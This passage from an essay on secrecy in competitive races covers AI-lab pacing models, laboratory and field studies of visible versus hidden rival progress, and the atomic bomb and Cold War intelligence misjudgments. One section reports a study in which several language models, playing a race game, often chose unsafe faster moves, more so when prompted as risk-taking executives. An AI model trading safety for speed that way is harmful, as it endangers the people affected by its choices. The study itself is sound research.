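When hidden work becomes dangerous matters a great deal for pacing. If it became dangerous in the second model as soon as a firm did it, a cheating firm would have to survive the whole lag before earning anything extra. At a hazard of 0.15 and the original illustrative numbers, racing from the start would be worth at most about 4.1, however long the lag, while pacing would still be worth 5. In the published model, a long lag undermines the agreement largely because it delays the danger of cheating as well as the reward. This comparison covers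 only a firm that earns money in the meantime, and a lab with no income might still take the risk.

### Why a firm might want to show its internal progress

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could follow the work from inside the company. A rival that learned of cheating immediately could respond before the cheater built up a lead. In the illustrative example with a hazard of 0.15, cheating would be worth 4 instead of 5 or more, and pacing would be an equilibrium even if products took years to reach the market.

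The evaluator would only have to report how capable the firm's best system was. The firm could keep its methods secret and wouldn't have to sell anything. Rivals learn about other companies' systems by using their products, and such reports could give them the same information about a lab without products, without forcing the lab to abandon its plan.

The proposal depends on the evaluator seeing all of a lab's work. If a lab could hide a second project from the evaluator, rivals would have little reason to believe a reassuring report. The second paper also assumes that both firms are ordinary profit-seekers, so it doesn't address the first paper's problem of a rival that might never stop. When trust is low, getting news sooner can encourage each firm to wait for the other.

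An evaluator might help more by raising trust than by shortening the detection lag. In the earlier table, cutting the lag from 3.3 years to one year eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop. Raising trust from 8.3% to 13% would restore it. An evaluator could raise trust by checking whether the lab has binding rules for when to stop, who can enforce them, and whether it has enough money to survive a long pause.

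## Experiments and field studies of visible and hidden progress

The models don't settle whether secrecy speeds a rival up or slows it down, because the answer depends on costs and prizes that nobody knows. Experiments can show how people behave when someone else controls what they see of a competitor. Most measure how much people work or pay, so their results concern speed and spending. Field studies cover inventors and companies with more at stake, but usually only one method or result becomes visible, rather than a whole organization's progress.

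### Races in which everyone sees the gap

Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's model, in which leaders invest more than followers. Players who were level invested more near the end, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race went on, which the theory doesn't explain. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened.

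Another patent-race experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, fits the theory better. Its players raced in random, anonymous pairs with complete information, and the experimenters varied who started ahead and how far away the target was. Tied players made the most effort, followed by leaders and then followers. Players also invested more after rounds in which they gained knowledge through spillovers. A lab that publishes nothing gives its rivals little of that knowledge, so its secrecy could slow them down even if they never thought about how far ahead it was.

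These experiments can show whether a visible gap discourages the player who is behind. To learn what that player would have done without seeing the gap, experimenters have to hide it from some players.

### Hiding the rival's score

Ludwig and Lünser (2012), in *Observing your competitor*, ran two-stage tournaments in which competitors either saw or didn't see each other's first-stage effort before the second stage. Players who saw they were behind worked harder than before, while those who saw they were ahead tended to ease off but still worked harder than their rivals. The larger the gap, though, the less effort people made in the second stage. Ludwig and Lünser think this is because people care about their standing as well as the prize.

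The players in this experiment saw each other's effort, much as SSI's competitors see its funding but not its results.

Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009), in *Feedback and Incentives*, had 208 students in Lyon add up sets of four two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. Some earned €0.10 for each correct answer. Others competed in pairs for €17, with nothing for the loser. A student's screen showed the other's score throughout, once after ten minutes, or only at the end. Every desk had a newspaper to read for anyone who wanted to stop.

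The students who competed for the prize got these results:

| Rival's score | Winner's correct answers | Loser's correct answers | Loser's attempts | Share of loser's attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 87.6 | 73.0 | 83.4 | 12.5% |
| Shown once | 86.9 | 64.9 | 76.6 | 15.2% |
| Shown throughout | 91.4 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 20.4% |

Winners and losers together averaged 80.3 correct answers when the score was hidden and 76.3 when it was always visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The losers alone did 16% worse when the score was always visible, which probably isn't due to chance.

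Eriksson and colleagues attribute the losers' decline mainly to mistakes, because the drop in attempts was not statistically significant. But on average, fewer attempts accounted for 6.4 of the 11.7 correct answers the losers lost, and more mistakes accounted for the other 5.3. Some losers may therefore have been discouraged as well as flustered, though it is hard to tell with only 22 pairs in the hidden condition and 24 in the other.

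Only three of the 48 students who could always see the score stopped early. One loser stopped after 14 minutes, and the winner saw this and stopped three minutes later. The others kept going, though most must have known who would win, since 23 of the 24 students who were behind at halftime lost.

The task also left little room to try harder. When the experimenters doubled the pay per answer in an extra session, students got only 2% more answers right. If seeing a rival's score had made students work harder, the effect would have been hard to detect in this experiment. Eriksson and colleagues cite two earlier studies of people on fixed pay, who had more room to increase their effort. In one, people stuffed more envelopes when they could see a partner's output. In the other, supermarket cashiers sped up when a fast colleague was working, but the effect was clear only when they could see each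 other's output.

### When the size of the prize matters

A newer experiment varied the prize as well as the information. Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026), in *Procuring New Ideas*, had 324 students in Hamburg play an innovation contest 60 times against changing opponents. Each player could first pay 1 point for a random number from 1 to 10, which stood for the quality of an idea. Each then decided whether to pay 10 points for a second number. The player with the highest number won 20, 40 or 100 points. Before the second decision, players learned either nothing about the rival's first number, only whether it was higher than their own, or its exact value.

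Suppose the prize is 40 points and the leader won't draw again. If the follower sees that the leader has a 5, a second draw gives the follower a 55% chance of winning, counting half of the ties. That chance is worth 22 points, so it makes sense to pay 10 for the draw. If the leader has a 9, the chance is 15%, which is worth only 6 points, so the follower should stop. Visible progress therefore encourages some followers and discourages others.

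Which effect is larger depends on the size of the prize. If it is small, people who can't see their rival's number don't take a second draw, though some would if they learned that the rival had done badly. If it is large, people take the second draw even without seeing the rival's number, and seeing it mostly leads some of them to skip a draw that is unnecessary or not worth taking.

| Prize | Predicted share investing, rival hidden | Predicted share, rival visible | Actual share, rival hidden | Actual share, rival visible |
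|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 13% | 40% | 42% |
| 40 | 40% | 32% | 45% | 46% |
| 100 | 65% | 56% | 60% | 58% |

The predictions come from the model's formulas, which allow any value, not only whole numbers. The actual shares are approximations calculated from Bossard and colleagues' regression. Hiding the rival's number changed investment by no more than about three percentage points at any prize, though the change was in the predicted direction at the lowest and highest prizes. The only clear difference between the information conditions was at the lowest prize, where players who saw the exact number invested about seven percentage points more often than those who saw only who was ahead.

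Both leaders and followers also invested more when the gap between their numbers was small. Once players knew the leading number, the gap should not have mattered, because a second number was as likely to beat a leader's 6 whether the follower had a 5 or a 1. Yet each extra point of distance lowered a follower's odds of investing by about 11% and a leader's by about 8%. People seem to compete harder in a close contest even when closeness brings no advantage.

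Bossard and colleagues consider their prediction for large prizes consistent with a 2025 laboratory study by Hudja and colleagues, in which a leaderboard could reduce effort. If AI companies see the prize as enormous relative to the cost of competing, this theory predicts that they work slightly harder when progress is hidden. The experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect.

### An AI race with the screens open

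*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) let players move faster at the expense of safety, a choice none of the players above had. The study recruited 340 people online, who raced in pairs, each playing a technology company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

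Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, which would wipe out the player's earnings from the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At the 90% level, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, the comparison they had planned to test. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behavior either. The finding in the paper's title came from unplanned analyses.

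It is also weaker than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate went the other way, with players who were further ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

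The game's rules, rather than fear of falling behind, may explain part of the effect. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player certain to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned 1.4 more points per round. In Stafford and colleagues' model, laggards who gamble do so because it might still let them win. An AI company that came second could also cause an accident, so it wouldn't have the losing player's immunity.

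The opponent's last move was a better predictor. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the other had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this association may not be causal, because each choice also depends on everything that came before it.

Every player could see the other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of secrecy. It does suggest that a player facing a hidden rival would have to guess, with no Unsafe choice to copy and no Safe one for reassurance. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds, so a player who assumed that a hidden rival always took risks would be wrong nearly half the time, and might take more risks because of that assumption.

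### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race, again with progress visible. The models' average rates of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 was at 33%, and GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average.

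The effect of being behind differed between models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87% and 84%. When the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Moving from the most cautious description of the executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested with the full range of descriptions.

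Such models may not follow the game well. Pham and colleagues audited only one of them, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The results are evidence about particular models given particular prompts, and a poor guide to how AI company leaders would react to a secretive competitor.

### Leaderboards with real money

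Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on visible progress comes from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of its contests, with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of 894 teams each. A public leaderboard showed teams how each submission had scored on part of the test data, but not the methods behind it.

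All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall estimated what would have happened without one. They built a model in which teams repeatedly decide whether to submit another attempt or quit, fitted it to the real contests, and removed the leaderboard from the model. The model produced 21% more submissions on average with the leaderboard than without it, and a top score 1.7% higher.

To check this without relying on the model, they ran 44 student contests and randomly gave half of them a leaderboard. The contests with leaderboards again had more submissions and better top scores.

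Part of the reason is that a team that can't see its rivals doesn't know whether another attempt is worthwhile, and it tends to quit too soon if attempts take a lot of work relative to the prize. The estimated benefit of the leaderboard was larger in contests like this. It was also larger where the best teams' scores varied a lot, because the lead changed more often and more teams thought they still had a chance.

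In this setting, hiding progress slowed people down. The 21% difference is far larger than any in Bossard and colleagues' experiment, but it is an average over everyone in a contest. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger teams, so some weaker teams may well have become discouraged even as the total rose.

This is hard to apply to AI labs for two reasons. Removing the leaderboard hides all the teams from one another, whereas a secretive lab hides only itself. If OpenAI and Google can still compare their models, much of the benefit of a leaderboard remains even without SSI. The Kaggle prizes were also small, typically about $30,000, and companies competing for something worth far more than their costs may be less likely to quit when they can't see a rival.

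### Patents, secret inventions and failed drugs

Patent applications show rivals the method as well as the result. Until 2000, the American patent office normally kept an application secret until it granted the patent. A new law then required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) studies this change by comparing American patents with European patents on the same inventions, since the law did not apply to the European ones.

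Under the new rule, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between more distantly related ones, which suggests that fewer people were repeating each other's work. Companies in fields with long waits for a patent had the most to gain from early publication, and they increased their research spending. A wait one standard deviation longer was associated with about 4% more spending.

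Gross studied the opposite change in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, also from 2023. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 applications, many of them in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. Companies that received these orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and further inventions based on them.

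The shift by the companies under secrecy orders is weak evidence about rivals, because those companies were the ones keeping the secrets. The loss of later inventions is more relevant, since it shows that outsiders did less with ideas they had never seen. But most outsiders didn't know that a particular invention existed, so they couldn't worry about it, whereas SSI's competitors know that it exists and that investors have given it billions of dollars. Gross's study therefore measures the effect of withholding ideas from rivals, but not the alarm a secretive lab might cause them.

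News of a failure can affect rivals as much as news of a success. In the 2021 paper *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger studied what drug developers did when a competitor abandoned a project. If the failed drug was for the same market and used the same technology as their own, they became more than twice as likely to drop their own project. They evidently took the failure as a sign that their drug wouldn't work either, and this outweighed the advantage of having one fewer competitor.

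Disclosure lowered effort here, probably for good reason, which fits the prediction that hidden failures keep rivals spending money on doubtful approaches. An AI lab's hidden failures could have this effect even if rivals didn't overestimate the lab, as long as they stayed as hopeful about those approaches as they were before.

### Do laggards lose heart?

The patent-race models predict that a firm will often quit when it sees it is far behind, but people rarely quit in laboratory experiments. Participants in Ludwig and Lünser's tournaments worked harder after falling slightly behind, and almost all the losing students in Lyon kept adding numbers until the last minute. The evidence for milder discouragement is better, because effort fell as the gap grew in experiments by Ludwig and Lünser and by Bossard and colleagues.

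The students in Lyon had little to gain by quitting, however. They would have avoided only a few minutes of arithmetic and could have read a newspaper instead. A company that drops out of a research race may save billions of dollars and can move its researchers to other work. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which students ran races either side by side or separately. Runners dropped out only when the prizes were large, and less often when they ran separately. This gives some support to the idea that hiding the gap keeps laggards going when the stakes are high, although average performance was about the same in both kinds of race.

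Pride may also matter more for people than for firms. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that students kept working because they didn't want to see themselves as quitters. An AI company's founder may feel the same way, but investors can stop funding the company.

### The missing rival

None of these studies includes a competitor like SSI, which is well funded and secretive but can see most of what its rivals do. Experimenters usually give both players the same budget and hide both players' progress or neither's, because this isolates the effect of information. The players also know the possible results. For example, a student in Hamburg who couldn't see the rival's number still knew it was no higher than 10.

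Field researchers can usually study secrecy only after it has ended. Patent applications become public, the wartime orders lapsed, and companies announce that they have dropped a drug. Without such records, researchers could not compare what rivals did with what those rivals would have done if they had known the truth. A lab that stayed opaque and then closed would leave almost nothing to study.

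Startups that operate in secret are the closest everyday equivalent, but their secrecy makes them hard to learn from. Those that succeed eventually announce themselves, while many that fail never do, so a study of the known ones would make secret startups look stronger than they are and worried competitors look wiser. Most secret startups are also too small to make a large company change its plans. To measure their effect, a researcher would need to know when rivals first heard of a startup, what they believed about it at the time, and how their spending changed afterwards.

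The missing rival would be easier to create in a laboratory. In Bossard and colleagues' game, the experimenters could give one player three first-stage draws instead of one and tell the other player about them. The richer player would see everything. The other player would see the richer player's best number in half of the contests, and in the rest would earn a bonus for guessing it accurately. The best of three draws is 8 on average, so if the guesses averaged 9, people would be overestimating a rich, secretive rival. Comparing how much they invested when the number was visible and when it was hidden would show whether secrecy made them compete harder or give up.

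## Secrecy in the race for the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union all studied whether uranium could make a bomb, and all tried to hide their progress. Each faced rich rivals it couldn't see, a situation no experiment has yet recreated. Many of their records are now public, so historians can compare what each side believed with what its rivals were doing. Nearly all of this evidence concerns speed and spending, and very little of it concerns safety.

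The race began when scientists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in 1938. A bomb could use either uranium-235, which had to be separated from the far more common uranium-238, or plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor. The American program, the Manhattan Project, produced both with British help and cost $2 billion. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put the German budget at 10 million marks, which was about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, or one five-hundredth of the American cost.

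### The Allied fear of a German bomb

The Allies had good reasons to worry about a German bomb. Fission was a German discovery, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, had stayed in Germany. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that a large part of a leading Berlin institute had worked on uranium since the spring of 1940. The Allies knew very little beyond that.

In the spring of 1942 James Conant, a chemist who helped run the American program, tried to estimate how far ahead the Germans could be. In reasoning quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he said they had started in 1939 with the same facts as everyone else, so if they were working hard they might be as much as a year ahead, but hardly more. If the first side to have the weapon would win the war, "three months' delay might be fatal." Conant used this argument to press for several production methods at once, because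 a program that picked only one might pick the slowest. His belief about a hidden rival led fairly directly to more spending.

Officials knew no more about German progress at the end of that year. A report held by the National Security Archive described it as "substantially unknown" and again allowed for a German head start of up to a year. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had by then decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.

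Conant gave the year as an upper limit, so he was preparing for a bad case rather than predicting one. Not everyone made that distinction. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies, working from incomplete information, came to assume that the German government was trying to build a bomb, which it wasn't.

The Allies had some evidence that Germany was not ahead in the race, because German physicists never stopped publishing. Popp and colleagues count about 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals, many by people whom a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, read the papers from the first years of the war and found them reassuring. Klaus Fuchs, who worked with him, thought little of a German paper on separating isotopes, but warned that it might be meant to mislead. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos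 laboratory that designed the American bombs, could not rule out the same about another paper, which seemed to show that the Germans were far behind.

The Allies therefore had decent evidence of German weakness that they could not safely act on. Reading more of the German journals would have helped, and Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied them systematically. But even a thorough survey could not have ruled out a trick, and falling for one would have meant facing a German bomb.

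### How much of the pace came from fear

Fear of Germany alone does not explain the pace of the American bomb program. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German uranium work in 1939, but the government's first research grant was $6,000. The large program began only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The Nuclear Museum records that when a colleague described such a weapon to Conant that September, he answered that "we must do it first". The following March, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, assured the president that he had expedited the work in every way possible (*Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942).

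The Americans had feared a German bomb for two years before they spent much money on building their own. In 1941 they also came to believe that it was possible to build one in time. Both beliefs mattered, because a German program would be no threat if a bomb were impossible, and building one would be less urgent if nobody else were trying. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 added a third reason to hurry, and there is no way to measure how much each reason contributed.

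Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who trace the remark to Newsweek in 1947, use it to support their view that uncertainty about Germany helped put speed ahead of safety. They say he wrote it to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945. The remark is good evidence of Einstein's motives, but he had no part in the Manhattan Project, and the British concluded without him that a bomb was feasible.

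Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the case of Edward Teller as evidence about safety. Teller, a physicist, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he urged the government to delay so that the scientists could do more calculations. They did, and found the danger improbable, although some of them kept worrying until the first test. This is weak evidence that a hidden rival made anyone careless, because the scientists did check, and Germany had already surrendered when they ran the test in July 1945.

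### After the Allies found no German bomb

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe to investigate German atomic research. By November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. If fear of Germany had been the only reason to continue the Manhattan Project, work on it should then have slowed down.

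One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave. A Polish physicist on the British team, he had joined to make sure that Hitler would not be the only one with the bomb. When he saw how long the Americans were taking, he began to doubt that the Germans could win the race, but he stayed because he couldn't be sure they wouldn't find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

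*Rotblat Account* describes why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Los Alamos security forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues didn't hear the argument for leaving from the only person who had acted on it.

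The project did not slow down when Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his laboratory never worked harder to speed things up than in the months that followed. By then the project's leaders had other aims. Rotblat had heard Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, finds that the scientists' fear of German atomic bombs was already easing in 1943, while their fear about the postwar world was growing.

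The decision to finish a program differs from the decision to start one, so the bomb project's continuation does not show that the German threat had only ever been a pretext. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in the middle of 1944, and the first big plutonium reactor started up that September. By November the government had paid for most of the plants and expected bombs within a year. Popp and colleagues describe the project's immense momentum by 1944. As an invented example, suppose a weapon is worth $1 billion to a government and costs $2 billion. The government shouldn't start. But if it has already spent $1.5 billion because of a false alarm, it should finish, since another $500 million gets it a weapon worth $1 billion. A mistaken belief about a hidden rival can therefore start a program that continues after the mistake is discovered.

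### What the Germans thought of the Americans

The Germans made the opposite mistake and underestimated American progress. In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* includes excerpts from the evening of 6 August, when the scientists heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg first thought that some American dilettante was bluffing. In GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, says that he hadn't expected a bomb for another twenty years. If the Americans really had one, he adds, they had been "very clever in keeping it secret."

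German scientists had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that they expected the Allies to be desperate to buy their reactor research after the war. He also found a list of questions from early 1945 in which German intelligence asked a radio agent, secretly controlled by the FBI, where the Americans produced heavy water, which the German reactor design required, and how they shielded their laboratories. By then the Americans were running enormous reactors that used graphite instead. Whoever wrote the questions knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project and seems mainly to have wanted help with a reactor.

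Groves also tried to mislead the Germans. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris describes how he used captured German agents to do this in 1944. His security staff wanted the agents to report that America was doing no atomic work. Groves instead had them report a little work at a few universities, and supplied the names of people who had nothing to do with the project. He thought the Germans would find a small effort easier to believe than none. Wellerstein replied that Germans running a well-organized program would have asked why Enrico Fermi, the most famous nuclear physicist in America, wasn't on the list.

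### Whether secrecy let them relax

American secrecy certainly left the Germans complacent, but it is much harder to show that it slowed them down, because they took their main decisions before the Americans had much to hide. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German army received orders to drop research that would not produce weapons in time. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. The Manhattan Project formally began that August. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs at best, and only with an all-out effort from about mid-1940.

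There were many other causes. The book review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025) lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage to ask for 120,000 workers in 1942. Kurt Diebner, who had run a rival research group, complained that officials cared only about immediate results.

Secrecy may still have affected how hard the Germans tried. Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, writes that they kept up their research after 1942 because the Americans, with far greater resources, were apparently working on the same thing. This vague suspicion was enough to sustain a small program. If the Germans had known that the Americans were spending hundreds of millions of dollars, they would probably have tried harder, though they could hardly have built a bomb in time.

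That knowledge would also have shown them that the weapon was feasible. On the night of 6 August, Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had never believed anyone could get it pure. He guessed about a ton, which was far too much. Eight days later he gave his colleagues the outline of a proper calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done one in nearly six years of war. He had little else to do at Farm Hall, so the news may not be the only reason he did it then. But the sequence fits Choi's model, in which a rival's success proves that the task is possible.

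The transcripts are not fully reliable. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) notes that no recordings survive, that the British transcribed only what they thought important, and that most of the text exists only in English translation. Wellerstein adds that some of the scientists may have suspected the microphones. Within days they were also working on a flattering explanation, that they had never really wanted a bomb. Heisenberg gave two accounts of how he answered when asked during the war about an American bomb. In one he had called it impossible, and in the other entirely possible. The scientists' disbelief on the first evening is more trustworthy than what they said later, because they had not yet had time to agree on a story.

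### What the Soviets read into the missing papers

The Germans could have noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals. Hahn remarked on it at Farm Hall, but by then it no longer mattered. A young Soviet physicist noticed the disappearance in 1942 and wrote to Stalin.

Physicists themselves arranged to keep their atomic research secret. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, describes how a group of them tried in 1939 to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists accepted, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and publication continued for about another year. In 1940, American physicists proposed a committee to control what their journals printed.

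Published papers had already alerted some Soviet scientists. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), Maslov cited recent research, most of it from abroad, as evidence that a uranium chain reaction was possible, and called for military work on it. Soviet scientists could infer from the later silence that the Americans were taking the idea seriously, which they could not have learned from the papers.

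In 1940 Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and he expected foreign physicists to respond. Later, as a Red Army officer, he got hold of some recent foreign journals and found that nobody was citing his work or publishing on fission at all. He correctly concluded that the Americans were building a bomb in secret, and urged Stalin to do the same.

The influence of Flerov's guess about the Western project is less certain, because spies were reporting the same thing. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944), Merkulov, the state security chief, writes that in 1942 and 1943 his service obtained important data on the start of American work. Stalin began a small weapons program at around that time. Archivists summarizing a letter to Beria from Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, credit both Stalin's own scientists and the intelligence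 reports for this. According to Scientific Russia's *In 1913 the Russian Physicist Georgy Flerov Was Born*, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project. His guess may have prepared them to believe the spies, but it doesn't seem to have been enough on its own.

Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, gave the silence more weight. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes him as saying that the lack of any American response to the discovery was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet conviction. Golovin said this when the Soviet Union still did not admit to atomic espionage, so he had a reason to stress the inference from silence and leave out the spies.

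Neither source of information led to a crash program during the war, when the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had little to spare. Stalin started one in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he put Beria in charge of a special committee with enormous resources. American secrecy had given the Soviets a reason to start, but the public use of the bomb sped them up much more.

### The bomb that came too early

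After the war the Americans were guessing about a hidden Soviet program. Their estimates varied a great deal.

| When | Who | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant, about any capable nation | Within three or four years |
| 1945 | Groves | In up to 20 years |
| August 1945 | Two of the Farm Hall scientists | Not within ten years |
| October 1946 | American intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
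| July 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest date the CIA had thought possible and nearly four years before the date it had thought most probable. The CIA repeated its estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test, while other officials were still analyzing the radioactive dust that an American aircraft had collected.

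Groves thought the Soviets lacked good uranium ore and the industry to use it. The Americans also did not know how much help the Soviets had received. Fuchs, the physicist who had read German papers for the British, had gone on to Los Alamos and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Bush and Conant estimated the speed of the Soviet program more accurately than most, simply by assuming that a capable country could do in a few years what the Americans had done.

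The Americans gave the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb, fairly low priority while they believed they had years to spare. Five months after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, President Truman publicly committed the country to developing it. As with Sputnik eight years later, the Americans stayed calm while Soviet progress was hidden and hurried once they discovered it. But the hydrogen bomb program would have been small in any case, because in 1949 nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work.

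### From governments to companies

The Americans overestimated the German bomb program and then underestimated the Soviet one. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because the German program was no easier to observe than the Soviet one. The more likely explanation is reputation, since people who couldn't see what their rivals were doing relied on what they already thought of them. Allied physicists had studied in Germany and held Heisenberg in awe, while Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry. The Germans shared the high opinion of German physics and made little effort to check what the Americans were doing.

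We can't infer from these cases how often secrecy alarms a rival and how often it reassures one. They all come from one chain of events, involve many of the same people, and are famous because the bomb worked. Historians have far less reason to study secret programs that alarmed no rival and produced nothing.

The wartime examples are also a poor guide to the size of any effect among companies. Conant was weighing the possible loss of a world war, which no board of directors has to do. Roosevelt could fund the Manhattan Project without explaining it to most of Congress, whereas a company that suspects a competitor of a breakthrough must persuade investors to pay for the response. Researchers can also move between competing companies, so fewer secrets may last as long. Still, a company can repeat the decision of November 1944 to continue the Manhattan Project. Once it has paid for a data center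 because of a rumor about a secretive lab, it will want to use it even if the rumor turns out to be false.

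## Cold War misjudgments of secret missile and biological weapons programs

The Soviet atomic test in 1949 surprised American analysts, but from 1955 to 1961 they made the opposite mistake, greatly overestimating first how many long-range bombers and then how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. Soviet officials may have made a similar mistake about American biological weapons. Nearly all of this evidence concerns spending and the number of weapons each side built, not safety.

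### The same ten bombers

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviets probably flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20. They assumed there might be 40, since an air force can never fly all its planes at once. Analysts also measured the floor space of Soviet bomber factories. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalls that they forecast 500 bombers by 1961. That year, the Soviets had about 150 heavy bombers, and the Americans had 555 B-52s.

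The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, exposed the error early. Its photographs of nine long-range bomber bases in July 1956 showed no Bisons. According to *Metz, France*, a museum page about the flights, the White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. But the CIA had to hide the source of its new figures, so the public argument continued.

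Analysts had also warned that they might be wrong. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) described what the Soviets could build by 1959, and noted that the Soviets might prefer to concentrate on missiles. They did, and the Americans began to fear missiles instead of bombers, though Kaplan points out that the number they feared stayed at 500.

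### Four launchers

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik. By the end of the year the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

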